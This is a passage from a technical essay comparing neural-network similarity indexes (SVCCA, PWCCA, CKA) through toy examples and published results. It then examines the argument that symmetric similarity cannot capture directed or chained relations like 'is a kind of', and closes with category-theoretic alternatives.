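In the example, the variance of each column is proportional to its squared length, which is 1 for x₁ and 100 for 10·x₂. The light direction therefore accounts for 100/101, or 99.01%, of the variance in X′. This is just above the 99% threshold, so SVCCA drops the animal direction. It then correlates only x₂ with x₁, and the score is 0.

A slightly different cutoff would have reversed this. At 99.5%, both directions stay and the score is 1. The founding paper is ambiguous about how to apply the cutoff, because its text refers to 99% of the variance while the formula in its appendix sums the singular values, not their squares. By that formula, the light direction accounts for only 10/11 of the total, or 91%, so both directions stay and the score is again 1. The example is deliberately extreme, but it shows how much the score can depend on a faint direction near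 the cutoff.

Morcos and colleagues replace the cutoff with a sliding scale. They compared layers during training with the same layers at the end, and found many canonical correlations still changing long after the network's performance had levelled off. The 100 directions that had settled early stayed settled, while the 100 least settled ones kept drifting. They took the drifting directions to be noise that the network does not need. Their index, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), gives each correlation a weight

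αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ · zⱼ|

where hᵢ is the i-th canonical pattern over the inputs and the zⱼ are the units of the first layer. A pattern that accounts for a lot of the layer's activity gets a large weight. The score is the weighted average of the ρᵢ.

With only one correlation, as between X′ and Y, weighting has no effect and PWCCA is 1. Comparing X′ with a layer Z = [x₁, x₃], where x₃ = (1, −1, −1, 1)/2 is uncorrelated with both x₁ and x₂, shows the effect of weighting. The correlations are 1 and 0, so mean CCA is 0.5. Weights from X′ are 1 for the animal pattern and 10 for the light pattern, so PWCCA is 1/11, or about 0.09. Weights from Z are equal, so PWCCA is 0.5. Swapping the layers therefore changes the PWCCA score, whereas mean CCA, SVCCA and CKA (described below) give the same score in either order.

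### From HSIC to CKA

Kornblith and colleagues start from the rows instead. They compute the Gram matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ and ask whether the two tables agree. One way to measure agreement is to multiply matching entries and add up the products. For symmetric tables, this sum is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of KL, and reordering the factors gives

Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖YᵀX‖²

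Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The left side compares inputs with inputs, while the right side compares units of Y with units of X, since each entry of YᵀX is the inner product of one unit from each. Because the two sides are equal, we don't have to decide which unit of X corresponds to which unit of Y.

The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which Arthur Gretton and colleagues proposed in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent, is this sum with centring built in:

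HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

The matrix H, which has 1 − 1/n on the diagonal and −1/n everywhere else, subtracts averages. If the columns of X and Y are already centred, H changes nothing, and HSIC is ‖YᵀX‖² / (n − 1)². This is the sum of the squared covariances between every unit of X and every unit of Y.

HSIC depends on scale, since doubling every activation in X makes it four times as large. CKA divides this out:

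CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

The factors of (n − 1)² cancel, which leaves the formula for linear CKA:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two centred Gram matrices. If each matrix is written out as one long list of numbers, CKA is the cosine similarity of the two lists.

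For the photographs, YᵀX′ is (1, 0), because x₁ has inner product 1 with itself and 0 with 10·x₂. The squared norm of YᵀX′ is therefore 1. X′ᵀX′ has 1 and 100 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √10,001, or about 100. YᵀY is 1, so CKA is about 1/100.

CKA and CCA differ in how they weight the directions in each layer. Kornblith and colleagues rewrite both in terms of the directions uᵢ and vⱼ that the SVD finds in the two layers. Mean *squared* CCA adds up the overlaps (uᵢ · vⱼ)² with equal weights. Linear CKA multiplies each overlap by λᵢλⱼ, the product of the variances along the two directions, before adding up and normalising. Directions with little variance still contribute to CKA, but so little that it needs no cutoff.

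So the same two layers score 1, 0 and 0.01. None of these is a mistake.

- Mean CCA of 1 means that a weighted sum of units in X′ can reproduce everything in Y. A linear probe could separate birds from fish perfectly in either layer.
- SVCCA of 0 means that the dominant pattern in X′ is uncorrelated with anything in Y.
- CKA of 0.01 means that the two layers lay out the photographs differently. In X′ the nearest neighbour of the bright bird is the bright fish, at distance 1, with the dim bird ten times as far away. In Y the two birds coincide.

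The score of 1 is the right guide to whether both networks distinguish birds from fish, but it is badly misleading about whether they treat the same photographs as similar.

CKA also has a kernel version, which replaces the inner product with another measure of similarity between inputs. The usual choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

which is close to 1 for near neighbours and close to 0 for distant points. The bandwidth σ sets what counts as near, and Kornblith and colleagues choose it as a fraction of the median distance between inputs. Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, cite a proof that the RBF version approaches the linear one as σ grows, and observe that most researchers simply use the linear kernel.

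CKA is also linked to probes. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Harvey and colleagues that linear CKA measures how well the best linear readouts from two representations agree, averaged over many possible decoding tasks. Even when this average is high, the readouts may disagree on a particular task, such as telling birds from fish.

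### What can change without changing the score

Each index is invariant to certain changes to either layer, meaning that they don't affect its score. All of the indices centre the data, so adding a constant vector to every row doesn't change the score.

| Index | Any invertible linear map | Rotation or reflection | Uniform scaling | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | Same score | Same score | Same score | Same score |
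| SVCCA | Same score only if the kept subspace stays the same | Same score | Same score | Same score |
| PWCCA | Can change | Can change | Same score | Same score |
| Linear CKA | Can change | Same score | Same score | Same score |
| RBF CKA | Can change | Same score | Same score if σ scales with the distances | Same score |

An invertible linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others, as long as it doesn't shrink any to zero. Raghu and colleagues want a score that doesn't change under such maps, because the next layer's weights can undo any of them.

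Kornblith and colleagues reply that training affects these versions differently. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, learns fastest along the directions with the most variance, so rescaling a direction changes what the network learns next. They also find that networks trained from different random starts develop similar large directions, and hence similar distances between inputs. A score that does not depend on scale cannot distinguish a pair of networks that agree only in their largest directions from a pair that agree only in their smallest. This is a good argument about how training shapes networks, but a weaker one about what a finished network can do, where Raghu and colleagues' point still holds.

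For example, if we multiply the feathers column in the toy table of animals by ten, the mean CCA between the old and new tables is 1, but their linear CKA is 0.84.

That score of 1 is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, however. If the second network instead swapped the vectors for robin and animal, so that "animal" had feathers and a red breast and "robin" had neither, mean CCA would still be 1. In fact, it would be 1 whatever the second network did with the four concepts. Centred responses to four inputs have only three dimensions, and the table has three columns that vary independently (feathers, red breast and gills), so weighted sums of those columns can reproduce any pattern of centred responses.

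Kornblith and colleagues prove the general version. If two layers both have at least as many units as there are inputs, and their rows are linearly independent, some invertible matrix A turns one into the other, XA = Y. In the square case, A is X⁻¹Y. An index that is invariant to every invertible map must then give X and Y the same score against any third layer. (With centred data, one dimension fewer is enough.) This is a problem for image networks. The first layers of one network in their experiments have 96 channels at each of 32 × 32 positions, or about 98,000 units, while the training set, CIFAR-10, has only 50,000 photographs. SVCCA is less affected because it drops some directions, but how much less depends on the cutoff.

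Linear CKA for the network with robin and animal reversed is 0.54. The score reflects the change in arrangement, but a reader can't tell from it which concepts moved, or that "is a kind of" now seems to be reversed.

### Which layers settle first

Raghu and colleagues, who introduced SVCCA, used it to study the order in which a network's layers learn. They trained a plain convolutional network and a residual network, in which shortcuts carry activations past some of the layers, to sort the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten categories. At several points during training, they compared every layer with every layer of the finished network. The layers reached their final form in order from the input upward, except for the very top layers. Morcos and colleagues later found the same order in recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time.

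"Final form" here ignores the changes that SVCCA ignores. A lower layer could keep rotating, or keep adjusting directions with little variance, and still score close to 1. This makes the practical test that Raghu and colleagues added valuable. In *Freeze Training*, they stopped updating the layers one at a time, from the bottom up, on a fixed schedule. This saves computation, because frozen layers need no corrections, and accuracy on new photographs rose slightly. If the lower layers had still needed important changes, freezing them should have lowered accuracy.

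They also correlated each layer of a larger classifier with the classifier's output for individual categories. The curves for husky and eskimo dog stayed close together through the network, as did those for two kinds of terrier. The curve for fire engine rose much earlier.

Morcos and colleagues used projection weighting to compare five networks trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels with five trained on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. In the later layers, the networks trained on correct labels were more similar to one another than the memorising networks were. The memorising networks were no more similar to one another than to the networks trained on correct labels. Wider networks also converged to more similar solutions than narrower ones.

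### Finding the matching layer

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a test for similarity indexes. It uses ten networks of the same design, trained from different random starts. For each layer in one network, the test finds the layer in another network with the highest similarity score. If the index works, this should be the layer in the same position. They ran the test on a ten-layer image network trained on CIFAR-10, leaving out the output layer, so guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

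They also ran it on the encoders of translation models that use the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Each encoder has 12 sublayers, so guessing would be right about 8% of the time. They took activations at four points in each sublayer, and the table gives the range over these points.

| Index | Image networks (% correct) | Transformers (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |
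| Mean squared CCA | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |
| SVCCA, mean | 9.9 | 75.9–89.5 |
| SVCCA, mean squared | 15.1 | 84.7–90.8 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 × median distance | 99.1 | 89.1–98.1 |

In the image networks, CKA found the right layer almost every time, while the CCA-based methods did about as well as guessing or worse. Mean CCA may do worse than guessing because it favours whichever layer has the most units. Trying other cutoffs for SVCCA did not help. Linear HSIC, which is CKA without normalisation, scored 22.2%, so normalisation is essential to CKA's success.

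In the transformer column, by contrast, every index does far better than guessing, and linear CKA beats plain CCA at only one of the four points. The transformer test used 75,804 tokens as inputs, many more than a layer has units, and all layers were equally wide. This fits the explanation that CCA fails when there are too many units for the number of inputs. So the gap between 99.3 and 1.4 is mostly evidence about wide convolutional layers. For language models with plenty of tokens, the choice between CCA and CKA has to depend on which invariances a researcher wants.

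The test also assumes that layers in the same position should be most similar. That is reasonable for networks of the same design, but Kornblith and colleagues themselves call the general problem of measuring similarity ill-defined, because it is unclear which aspects of a representation an index should measure.

Kornblith and colleagues used CKA more persuasively when they checked it against probes. They made an image network deeper by repeating its layers. Doubling the depth improved accuracy, but at eight times the depth accuracy got worse, and CKA showed that more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. They then trained a logistic regression probe on each layer, and its accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. Two quite different methods therefore indicated that the extra layers were doing almost nothing.

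### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now mostly apply the indexes to much larger models than those in the layer-matching studies, and CKA is the usual choice. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) call it a dominant tool for comparing deep representations, but they also find that raw scores rise with network width.

CKA is most often used to find where further training changes a model. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) cites a 2020 finding that training BERT for a specific task mainly changes its top layers. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for four newer models. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) compares copies of one model that were each fine-tuned for translation with a different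 language. Their early layers stayed almost identical to the original model's. For the text being translated, the copies stayed alike even at layer 36, with CKA often above 0.95. For the text being produced, CKA between copies fell below 0.20 in some cases, which is roughly what one would expect because the copies were producing different languages.

Chan and colleagues compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Using linear CKA, they found that the overall arrangement of tokens was preserved. They measured the local arrangement separately, by the overlap between each token's nearest neighbours in the two models, and found that it had changed.

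*Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) applies CKA to machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of some training data without training a new model. The paper compares each "unlearned" image classifier with ten models trained from scratch without the category to be forgotten. On photographs from that category, another model trained from scratch had an average CKA of 0.800 with the ten, which is the baseline needed to interpret the other scores. Two unlearning methods, SSD and Amnesiac, both cut accuracy on the category to zero, but their CKA scores were 0.603 and 0.087.

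Other researchers hold the model fixed and vary its instructions. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) gives a language model the same question under different system prompts and computes CKA at every layer, with tokens as the rows. Others compare different models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) computes linear CKA for all 91 pairs among 14 language models, with SVCCA as a check. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) relates CKA between two language models to how they behave when they interact. It averages the score over all pairs of layers from the two models, not just pairs at the same position.

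SVCCA is now used mainly alongside CKA and as a basis for new measures. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) uses it to compare independently trained models that turn texts into vectors, and finds consistently high correlations. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) trains one probe to predict the true number of objects in a picture and another to predict the number the model will give, then runs SVCCA on the probes' weights to see whether they use the same directions. *Looking Inside LLMs* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between tokens, then links the most similar heads into a network and studies its shape.

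These papers calculate SVCCA in different ways. *Ventriloquist LLMs* keeps the top 64 or 128 directions, however much of the variance they explain. Huang and colleagues keep enough directions to explain a set share of the variance, such as 99%, but replace the average correlation with a sum that gives extra weight to correlations near 1. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) uses the official code, which prunes only directions with almost no variance and has a default threshold of 0.98. As the photographs showed, changing the cutoff can move a score from 0 to 1, so SVCCA scores from different papers are comparable only if their cutoffs match.

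## The objection: similarity cannot express one-way or chained relations

Miyashita names probing classifiers, SVCCA and CKA as targets of the objection but states it only briefly. The full objection contains several claims, most of them older than SVCCA and CKA. Psychologists raised them against models that treat human similarity judgments as distances, and philosophers against theories that build meaning out of similarity.

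### A symmetric score gives a symmetric relation

Suppose we count concept a as related to concept b whenever their similarity reaches a threshold t:

a ~ b if s(a, b) ≥ t

If s is symmetric, then s(a, b) and s(b, a) are the same number, so either both reach t or neither does, and the relation holds in both directions or in neither. The same is true for any other threshold, and for any rule that uses only the score for that pair, such as "between 0.5 and 0.8". "Is a kind of" holds from robin to bird but not from bird to robin, so no rule of this type can match it.

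Cosine similarity distinguishes the related pairs of toy vectors from the unrelated ones, but because it is symmetric, it can't give the direction of the relation. The four pairs in which one concept is a kind of the other have cosines between 0.58 and 0.82, while the two unrelated pairs have 0.50 and 0.41, so a threshold of 0.55 separates the two groups.

But each of those four pairs could point either way, which gives 16 possible arrangements. If we also require a partial order, 12 of them drop out. For example, if a robin is a kind of animal and an animal is a kind of fish, a robin would have to be a kind of fish, and that pair is below the threshold. Four arrangements remain, with animal at the top or the bottom and robin either below or above bird. The cosines fit all four equally well, including the one in which an animal is a kind of bird and a bird is a kind of robin. (The lengths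 of the toy vectors would help, but cosine ignores them.)

Even this partial success is fragile, because centring gives robin and animal exactly the same cosine as bird and fish.

### People's similarity judgments are not symmetric

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that symmetry is a poor assumption even for similarity. He was criticizing the standard practice in psychology of representing objects as points and dissimilarity as the distance between them. He noted that we say the son resembles the father, not that the father resembles the son.

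He then tested the idea on 21 pairs of countries in which one country was more prominent than the other. Out of 69 students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. In all 21 pairs, most students put the less prominent country first. Two more groups of 77 students rated the similarity of each pair on a 20-point scale, with the order of the countries reversed between the groups. Ratings were significantly higher on average when the more prominent country came second.

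These results could reflect habits of phrasing more than similarity, but Tversky also reports an experiment that needed no sentences. He and Yoav Cohen flashed pairs of letters on a noisy screen, and 32 people pressed a key to show whether the letters were the same. One letter, known in advance, was the standard. People wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the other letter was part of the standard, as F is part of E, and 12.4% of the time when the standard was part of the other letter.

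Tversky's explanation replaces points with sets of features. If A and B are the features of a and b, his *contrast model* gives the similarity of a to b as

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

Here f measures how prominent a set of features is. Shared features raise the similarity, and the features that only one of the two has lower it. The weights θ, α and β cannot be negative. If f adds up over separate features, subtracting the score in one order from the score in the other gives

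S(a, b) − S(b, a) = (α − β)(f(B) − f(A))

The two orders therefore agree if α = β, or if the two things are equally prominent. Tversky assumes that people focus on the subject of a comparison, so α is larger than β. North Korea is therefore more similar to China than China is to North Korea, because China is more prominent.

Tversky also gives a ratio version, which with one choice of weights is the share of a's features that b also has. In the toy table, this share is 1 when a is animal and b is bird, robin or fish, and when a is bird and b is robin. For every other ordered pair of distinct concepts, it is at most 2/3. A threshold of 1 therefore recovers all four "is a kind of" relations, read from the general concept to the specific one. So the proof about thresholds rules out symmetric scores, but not all one-way scores.

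The psychological evidence supports the objection only indirectly, however. People may judge North Korea to be more like China than the reverse, but North Korea isn't a kind of China. Prominence is different from generality, so a score that matched people's asymmetric judgments perfectly could still reverse the order of a taxonomy. Tversky also thought that symmetry holds in many contexts and is a useful approximation in many others.

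### Groups instead of a hierarchy

Making similarity transitive would not let it express a hierarchy, even though a hierarchy needs chains. Similarity is already reflexive and symmetric, so adding transitivity would make it an equivalence relation, which can only sort things into separate groups.

To see why, let the group of a be everything related to a, which includes a itself because the relation is reflexive. Suppose the groups of a and b share a member z. Then a ~ z and b ~ z. By symmetry, z ~ b, so by transitivity, a ~ b. Anything related to b is then related to a, and vice versa, so the two groups are the same. Two groups therefore either coincide or have no members in common, and no group can lie inside a larger one.

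In the toy table, the 0.55 threshold relates robin to animal and animal to fish. Making this relation transitive would relate robin to fish and put all four concepts in one group.

The only symmetric partial order is the one that relates each thing to itself and to nothing else. If a symmetric partial order relates a to b, it also relates b to a, and antisymmetry then requires a and b to be the same thing.

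One way around this is to use several thresholds, as in hierarchical clustering, which joins the most similar items first and merges groups as the threshold falls. At a threshold of 0.8, robin and bird form a group, while animal and fish stay separate. At 0.7, all four concepts belong to one group. This nesting orders groups rather than concepts, so it only resembles a taxonomy. Bird is next to robin inside the smaller group, not above it, and a person still has to recognise that group as "the birds".

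### Similarity does not chain

A cosine threshold usually doesn't produce clean groups, because closeness isn't transitive. "Gin" is close to "glass" and "glass" is close to "silicate", but "gin" isn't close to "silicate". The same happens with three vectors in a plane at 0°, 40° and 80° if the threshold is 0.7. Neighbouring vectors have a cosine of 0.77, so they count as related, but the outer two have a cosine of 0.17, so they don't.

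The toy vectors behave the same way at this threshold. Robin is related to bird and bird to animal, but robin and animal are not related because their similarity is only 0.58. A robin is just as much an animal as a bird is, but similarity decreases with each link in the chain.

"Is a kind of" holds across a chain of any length, but cosine similarity can weaken with each link. The angle between a and c can be as large as the sum of the angles between a and b and between b and c. So if both pairs have a cosine of at least t (for t between 0 and 1), the cosine of a and c can be as low as 2t² − 1. For t = 0.7, that is −0.02. Even a threshold of 0.9 guarantees only 0.62 after two links and 0.22 after three, and after four the cosine can be as low as −0.23.

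Gemel (2016), in *Problem geometrycznej reprezentacji podobieństwa w koncepcji przestrzeni pojęciowych Petera Gärdenforsa*, writes that similarity has to be reflexive, symmetric and transitive before distance can represent it. Requiring transitivity is too strong, as the three vectors show. Distances obey the triangle inequality, so the distance from a to c is at most the distance from a to b plus the distance from b to c. This limits how dissimilar a and c can be, but doesn't make them similar.

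Tversky doubted even the weaker claim. Following an example from William James, he pointed out that Jamaica is similar to Cuba, and Cuba was similar to Russia in 1977, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. If the first two similarities are strong enough, no arrangement of three points can fit all three judgments. He added that such examples don't necessarily refute the triangle inequality, since it depends on exact distances and not just on which pairs are closer.

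In the triangle example, Jamaica resembles Cuba in location, and Cuba resembled Russia in politics. Because the two comparisons rest on different features, Gemel argues that the example loses its force against distance models once context is taken into account, and that only the symmetry objection stands among the classic ones.

Philosophers have long distrusted similarity for a related reason. A speaker in Plato's *Protagoras* remarks that everything can be shown to be like everything else in some way. The blog Evolving Thoughts sets this passage beside Nelson Goodman's essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1970). Goodman called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". *Similarity After Goodman* (2011) uses Tversky's feature sets and a newer geometric theory to argue that Goodman had real insights but dismissed similarity too completely.

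In *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore point out that two things can be simply identical, but if they are similar, they are always similar in some respect. They observe that dogs are similar to cats, yet it isn't even roughly true that dogs are cats. Likewise, a high similarity score between "robin" and "bird" doesn't establish that a robin is a bird.

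Fodor and Lepore also argue that similarity cannot explain how the meanings of sentences are built from the meanings of words. If m is part of the meaning of a word, it is part of the meaning of any phrase containing that word. They claim that this fails once "is part of" becomes "is similar to part of". Their example is that cats are like leopards (both felines) and leopards are like explosions (both dangerous), but nothing in "the explosion caused a lot of damage" is like a cat.

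The example shows that similarity isn't transitive, but it doesn't refute the altered principle, which follows from the original one. If m is similar to something in the meaning of "leopard", and that something is also in the meaning of the whole sentence, then m is similar to something in the meaning of the whole sentence. Fodor and Lepore need the further premise that a theory that uses only similarities cannot assume the original principle.

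### Analogies have the same problem one level up

Comparing the steps from one word vector to another does not avoid the problem, even though each step has a direction. For the pairs A:B and C:D, the steps are r₁ = v_B − v_A and r₂ = v_D − v_C, and the usual test of an analogy is whether their cosine is high. This score is also symmetric, but between two relations instead of two concepts. Reversing both steps does not change it, so "robin is to bird as fish is to animal" scores exactly as high as "bird is to robin as animal is to fish".

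Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, tested whether people's judgments of analogies are symmetric. They took 500 comparisons between word pairs and showed each in both orders, to different people. Participants saw one pair, thought about how its words were related, then saw the other pair and rated how similar the relations were, from 1 to 7. Each order received about 50 ratings.

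The most striking case was angry:smile and exhausted:run, which had a mean rating of 4.76 with angry:smile first and 2.36 with exhausted:run first. Chen and colleagues suggest that someone who sees angry:smile first thinks "an angry person doesn't want to smile", which also fits exhausted:run. They suggest that someone who sees exhausted:run first thinks "running makes a person exhausted", which doesn't fit angry:smile because smiling doesn't make people angry. Hairdresser:comb and pitcher:baseball were rated 6.10 in that order and 4.84 in the reverse order.

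Such large effects weren't typical. The order made a statistically significant difference in 77 of the 500 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 25. That is good evidence that some analogies are asymmetric, but most comparisons showed no significant effect of order.

A second experiment tested chains of analogies. Nurse:patient is like mother:baby (one cares for the other), and mother:baby is like frog:tadpole (one is the other's parent), but nurse:patient isn't much like frog:tadpole. Across twelve such triads, people on average rated the two good analogies 5.44 and 5.43 out of 7, and the analogy between the outer pairs 2.99. Scores from two popular sets of word vectors, word2vec and GloVe, did not differ significantly among the three. Chen and colleagues chose triads they expected to fail, so the result shows that such failures occur but doesn't measure how common they are.

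They conclude that better word vectors cannot fix these violations. For symmetry, this is true of any method that ends in a cosine or a distance between two steps. The conclusion doesn't cover every way of using vectors, and Chen and colleagues suggest feature sets, probabilistic models and vector-space similarity measures that do not have to obey the rules of distance.

### Opposite taxonomies with a score of 1

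SVCCA and CKA raise a different problem because they compare whole representations. Take a representation X and its mirror image −X, in which every activation has the opposite sign. Each entry of the Gram matrix of −X is

(−xᵢ)·(−xⱼ) = xᵢ·xⱼ

so the two Gram matrices are identical, and linear CKA is 1. Flipping every sign is a rotation or reflection, so this is one case of the invariance that Chan and colleagues prove for linear CKA. RBF CKA and SVCCA share that invariance and give 1 as well.

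Suppose we add a fixed readout, meaning a weighted sum that uses the same weights for both representations. With the toy vectors and the weights (1, 1, 1, 1), the readout of X is 1 for animal, 2 for bird and fish, and 3 for robin, so a higher number means a more specific concept. The readout of −X is −1, −2, −2 and −3, so robin now has the lowest value and animal the highest.

Adding 1 to every entry of −X makes the reversal easier to see, because the entries become ordinary features again:

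| Concept | X | 1 − X |
|---|---|---|
| **animal** | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 1) |
| **bird** | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| **robin** | (1, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| **fish** | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |

SVCCA and CKA are unaffected by such a shift, so both are still 1. The rule "x is a kind of y if x has every feature that y has" gives the four correct relations when applied to X, but it reverses all four when applied to 1 − X, so that an animal is a kind of bird and a bird is a kind of robin.

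It is debatable whether this is a fault in the indexes. A network that stored 1 − X would presumably have later layers that read the features in reverse. It could then behave exactly like the network that stored X, so a score of 1 would be right. Raghu and colleagues give this reason for ignoring invertible linear maps.

The mirror image matters when something outside the representation stays fixed, as when a researcher trains a probe on one network and applies it unchanged to another, or uses the same probe to follow one network through training. In these cases, a high similarity score doesn't guarantee that the probe still works, or even that its order isn't reversed. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk argue more generally that SVCCA and CKA do not measure what becomes accessible to a fixed observer as the network learns.

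### An older argument about comparing networks

Philosophers had a version of this dispute before SVCCA and CKA existed. Paul Churchland, inspired by the neural networks of the 1980s, proposed that a brain represents things as positions in a space with one dimension for each neuron. Two people could then share a concept if their brains represented it at similar positions. Fodor and Lepore objected that no two brains have the same neurons, so there is no common space in which to compare the positions.

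Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered this in work published in 2000, which Churchland had already cited in 1998. They measured the distances between activation vectors within each network, then compared those distances across networks instead of comparing the vectors themselves. Networks trained on the same task had similar arrangements of activation vectors, even when their input encodings and numbers of units differed. CKA uses the same idea with inner products in place of distances.

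Churchland regarded this as a decisive reply. Fodor and Lepore thought it answered the wrong question, because the dimensions of Laakso and Cottrell's spaces are neurons, whereas the dimensions that matter for meaning are properties such as hardness or weight. Suppose that two people agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one also believes that rocks are more animate than turtles. They match perfectly on the shared dimensions, but Fodor and Lepore doubted that they have similar concepts of a rock.

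*Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* adds a simpler example. One person places dogs at "small" for size and "medium" for speed, and another places them at "small" for usefulness and "medium" for furriness. Both people put dogs in the same position, but they are thinking about different properties.

The same work tests the worry on networks, using representational similarity analysis (RSA), a close relative of CKA that correlates two tables of distances. The experimenters trained image classifiers on pictures that contained a planted clue to the category, in one study a single pixel. The networks learned to rely on the clue and did much worse without it. But when the clues had a suitable layout, the networks' RSA scores against recordings from macaque visual cortex were as high as those of networks trained on natural images. With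 an unsuitable layout, the scores fell. A high score therefore didn't show that the network and the monkey were responding to the same features.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism (the approach that models the mind with neural networks), Laakso and Cottrell's method meets the objection about different numbers of neurons. But the entry identifies more serious obstacles to building a traditional theory of meaning on similarity, because such a theory has to say when sentences are true. Churchland's side mostly rejects that requirement. The entry also describes Francisco Calvo Garzón's later objection that two people know such different things about their grandmothers that their activation patterns for "grandmother" are bound to be far apart.

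This dispute is about whether two networks mean the same thing, which is a broader question than whether similarity can express the direction of "is a kind of". The mirror image is more useful for the narrower question because it raises no puzzle about what the dimensions stand for. It needs only the same four features, turned upside down.

### Measures, networks and probes

A network can treat similarity asymmetrically even when the measure used to study it is symmetric. In 1996 Kitcher criticised neural networks themselves for relying on distances between activation patterns, which are symmetric, when Tversky had shown that human similarity judgements aren't. Thomas and Mareschal (1997) replied with a small experiment in *Connectionism and Psychological Notions of Similarity*. They trained networks to reproduce examples of three invented concepts, a, b and c, and measured the similarity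 of one concept to another by how little the second concept's network distorted examples of the first.

By ordinary distance, the similarity of b and c was 1.1 in either order. By the distortion measure, the similarity of b to c was 1.3, and that of c to b was 1.1. The networks treated the two orders differently even though the distances at their input were symmetric. These figures are averages over 12 runs with made-up data, so they show that asymmetry is possible but don't show that it matches human judgments.

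*What's in an embedding?* (Venkatasubramanian, 2024) makes a charge about language models that is related to Kitcher's. It describes their understanding as "geometry"-like and proposes adding an algebraic representation of knowledge so that they can reason and explain. The proofs above don't establish this claim about what the models lack, because they limit only what a researcher can conclude from a symmetric score, whatever the model has learned.

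The results about thresholds, groups and chains apply to raw similarity between concepts, such as cosines between word vectors, and the mirror-image argument applies to SVCCA and CKA. Neither argument rules out a trained probe. An ordinary linear probe doesn't compare pairs, so the symmetry of similarity doesn't limit it. If we retrain it on −X, its weights change sign but its predictions stay the same, because the labels determine the sign of its output.

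Cao and colleagues train a probe on ordered pairs of word senses, then swap the two senses and check its prediction again. The prediction should stay the same for a symmetric relation such as antonymy and switch between "hypernym" and "hyponym" for an asymmetric one. They also score, from 0 to 1, how well the probe's predictions follow chains of relations. The proof about symmetric scores does apply in full to Hewitt and Manning's distance probe.

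## The critics' alternative: meaning as directed relations

If similarity cannot supply direction or chains, researchers can start from relations that already have both. They define a concept by its pattern of relations, rather than placing robin and bird in a space and then asking how they are related. Category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies relations and how they combine, makes this idea precise, and several researchers have applied it to language models.

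### Arrows before objects

A category has objects and arrows between them. An arrow from a to b and an arrow from b to c must combine into an arrow from a to c. Every object also has an arrow to itself, and combining it with another arrow leaves that other arrow unchanged. In a chain of three arrows, it does not matter which adjacent pair we combine first. No rule requires an arrow from a to b to have a matching arrow from b to a.

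Every partial order gives a category. For the four toy concepts, the category has an arrow from each concept to everything it is a kind of, including itself. A category must also have an arrow from the start of any chain to its end, so nobody has to measure whether the chain from robin to animal holds.

Now write down, for each concept, everything its arrows reach:

- robin: robin, bird, animal
- bird: bird, animal
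- fish: fish, animal
- animal: animal

No two lists are the same, so a concept's list is enough to identify it. The list for bird is contained in the list for robin, because a robin is a kind of bird. More generally, the Yoneda lemma implies that an object's arrows to all the objects of a category determine it up to isomorphism. This is the best argument for starting with relations, because the arrows alone preserve an object's full place in the structure, including the direction of every link, which is lost if only the cosines are kept.

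### A category of texts

Bradley, Terilla and Vlassopoulos (2021), in *An enriched category theory of language*, treat pieces of text as objects in a category, with an arrow from x to y when y contains x. These arrows don't capture how much more common "red firetruck" is than "red idea", a difference the three regard as part of the meaning of "red". So they give each arrow a number π(y|x), the probability that x continues as y. Mathematicians call a category with such values on its arrows *enriched*.

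In their illustration, the arrow from "red" to "red firetruck" has the value 0.02, and the arrow from "red" to "red idea" has the value 0.00001. The value from "red" to "blue sky" is 0, since "blue sky" does not contain "red". The value from "red firetruck" back to "red" is also 0, because continuing a text cannot make it shorter. Any arrow between two different texts therefore runs in only one direction.

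The arrows chain by multiplication. Suppose that "red firetruck" continues as "red firetruck sped past" with probability 0.1. Then "red" continues as "red firetruck sped past" with probability 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. In general,

π(z|y) · π(y|x) = π(z|x)

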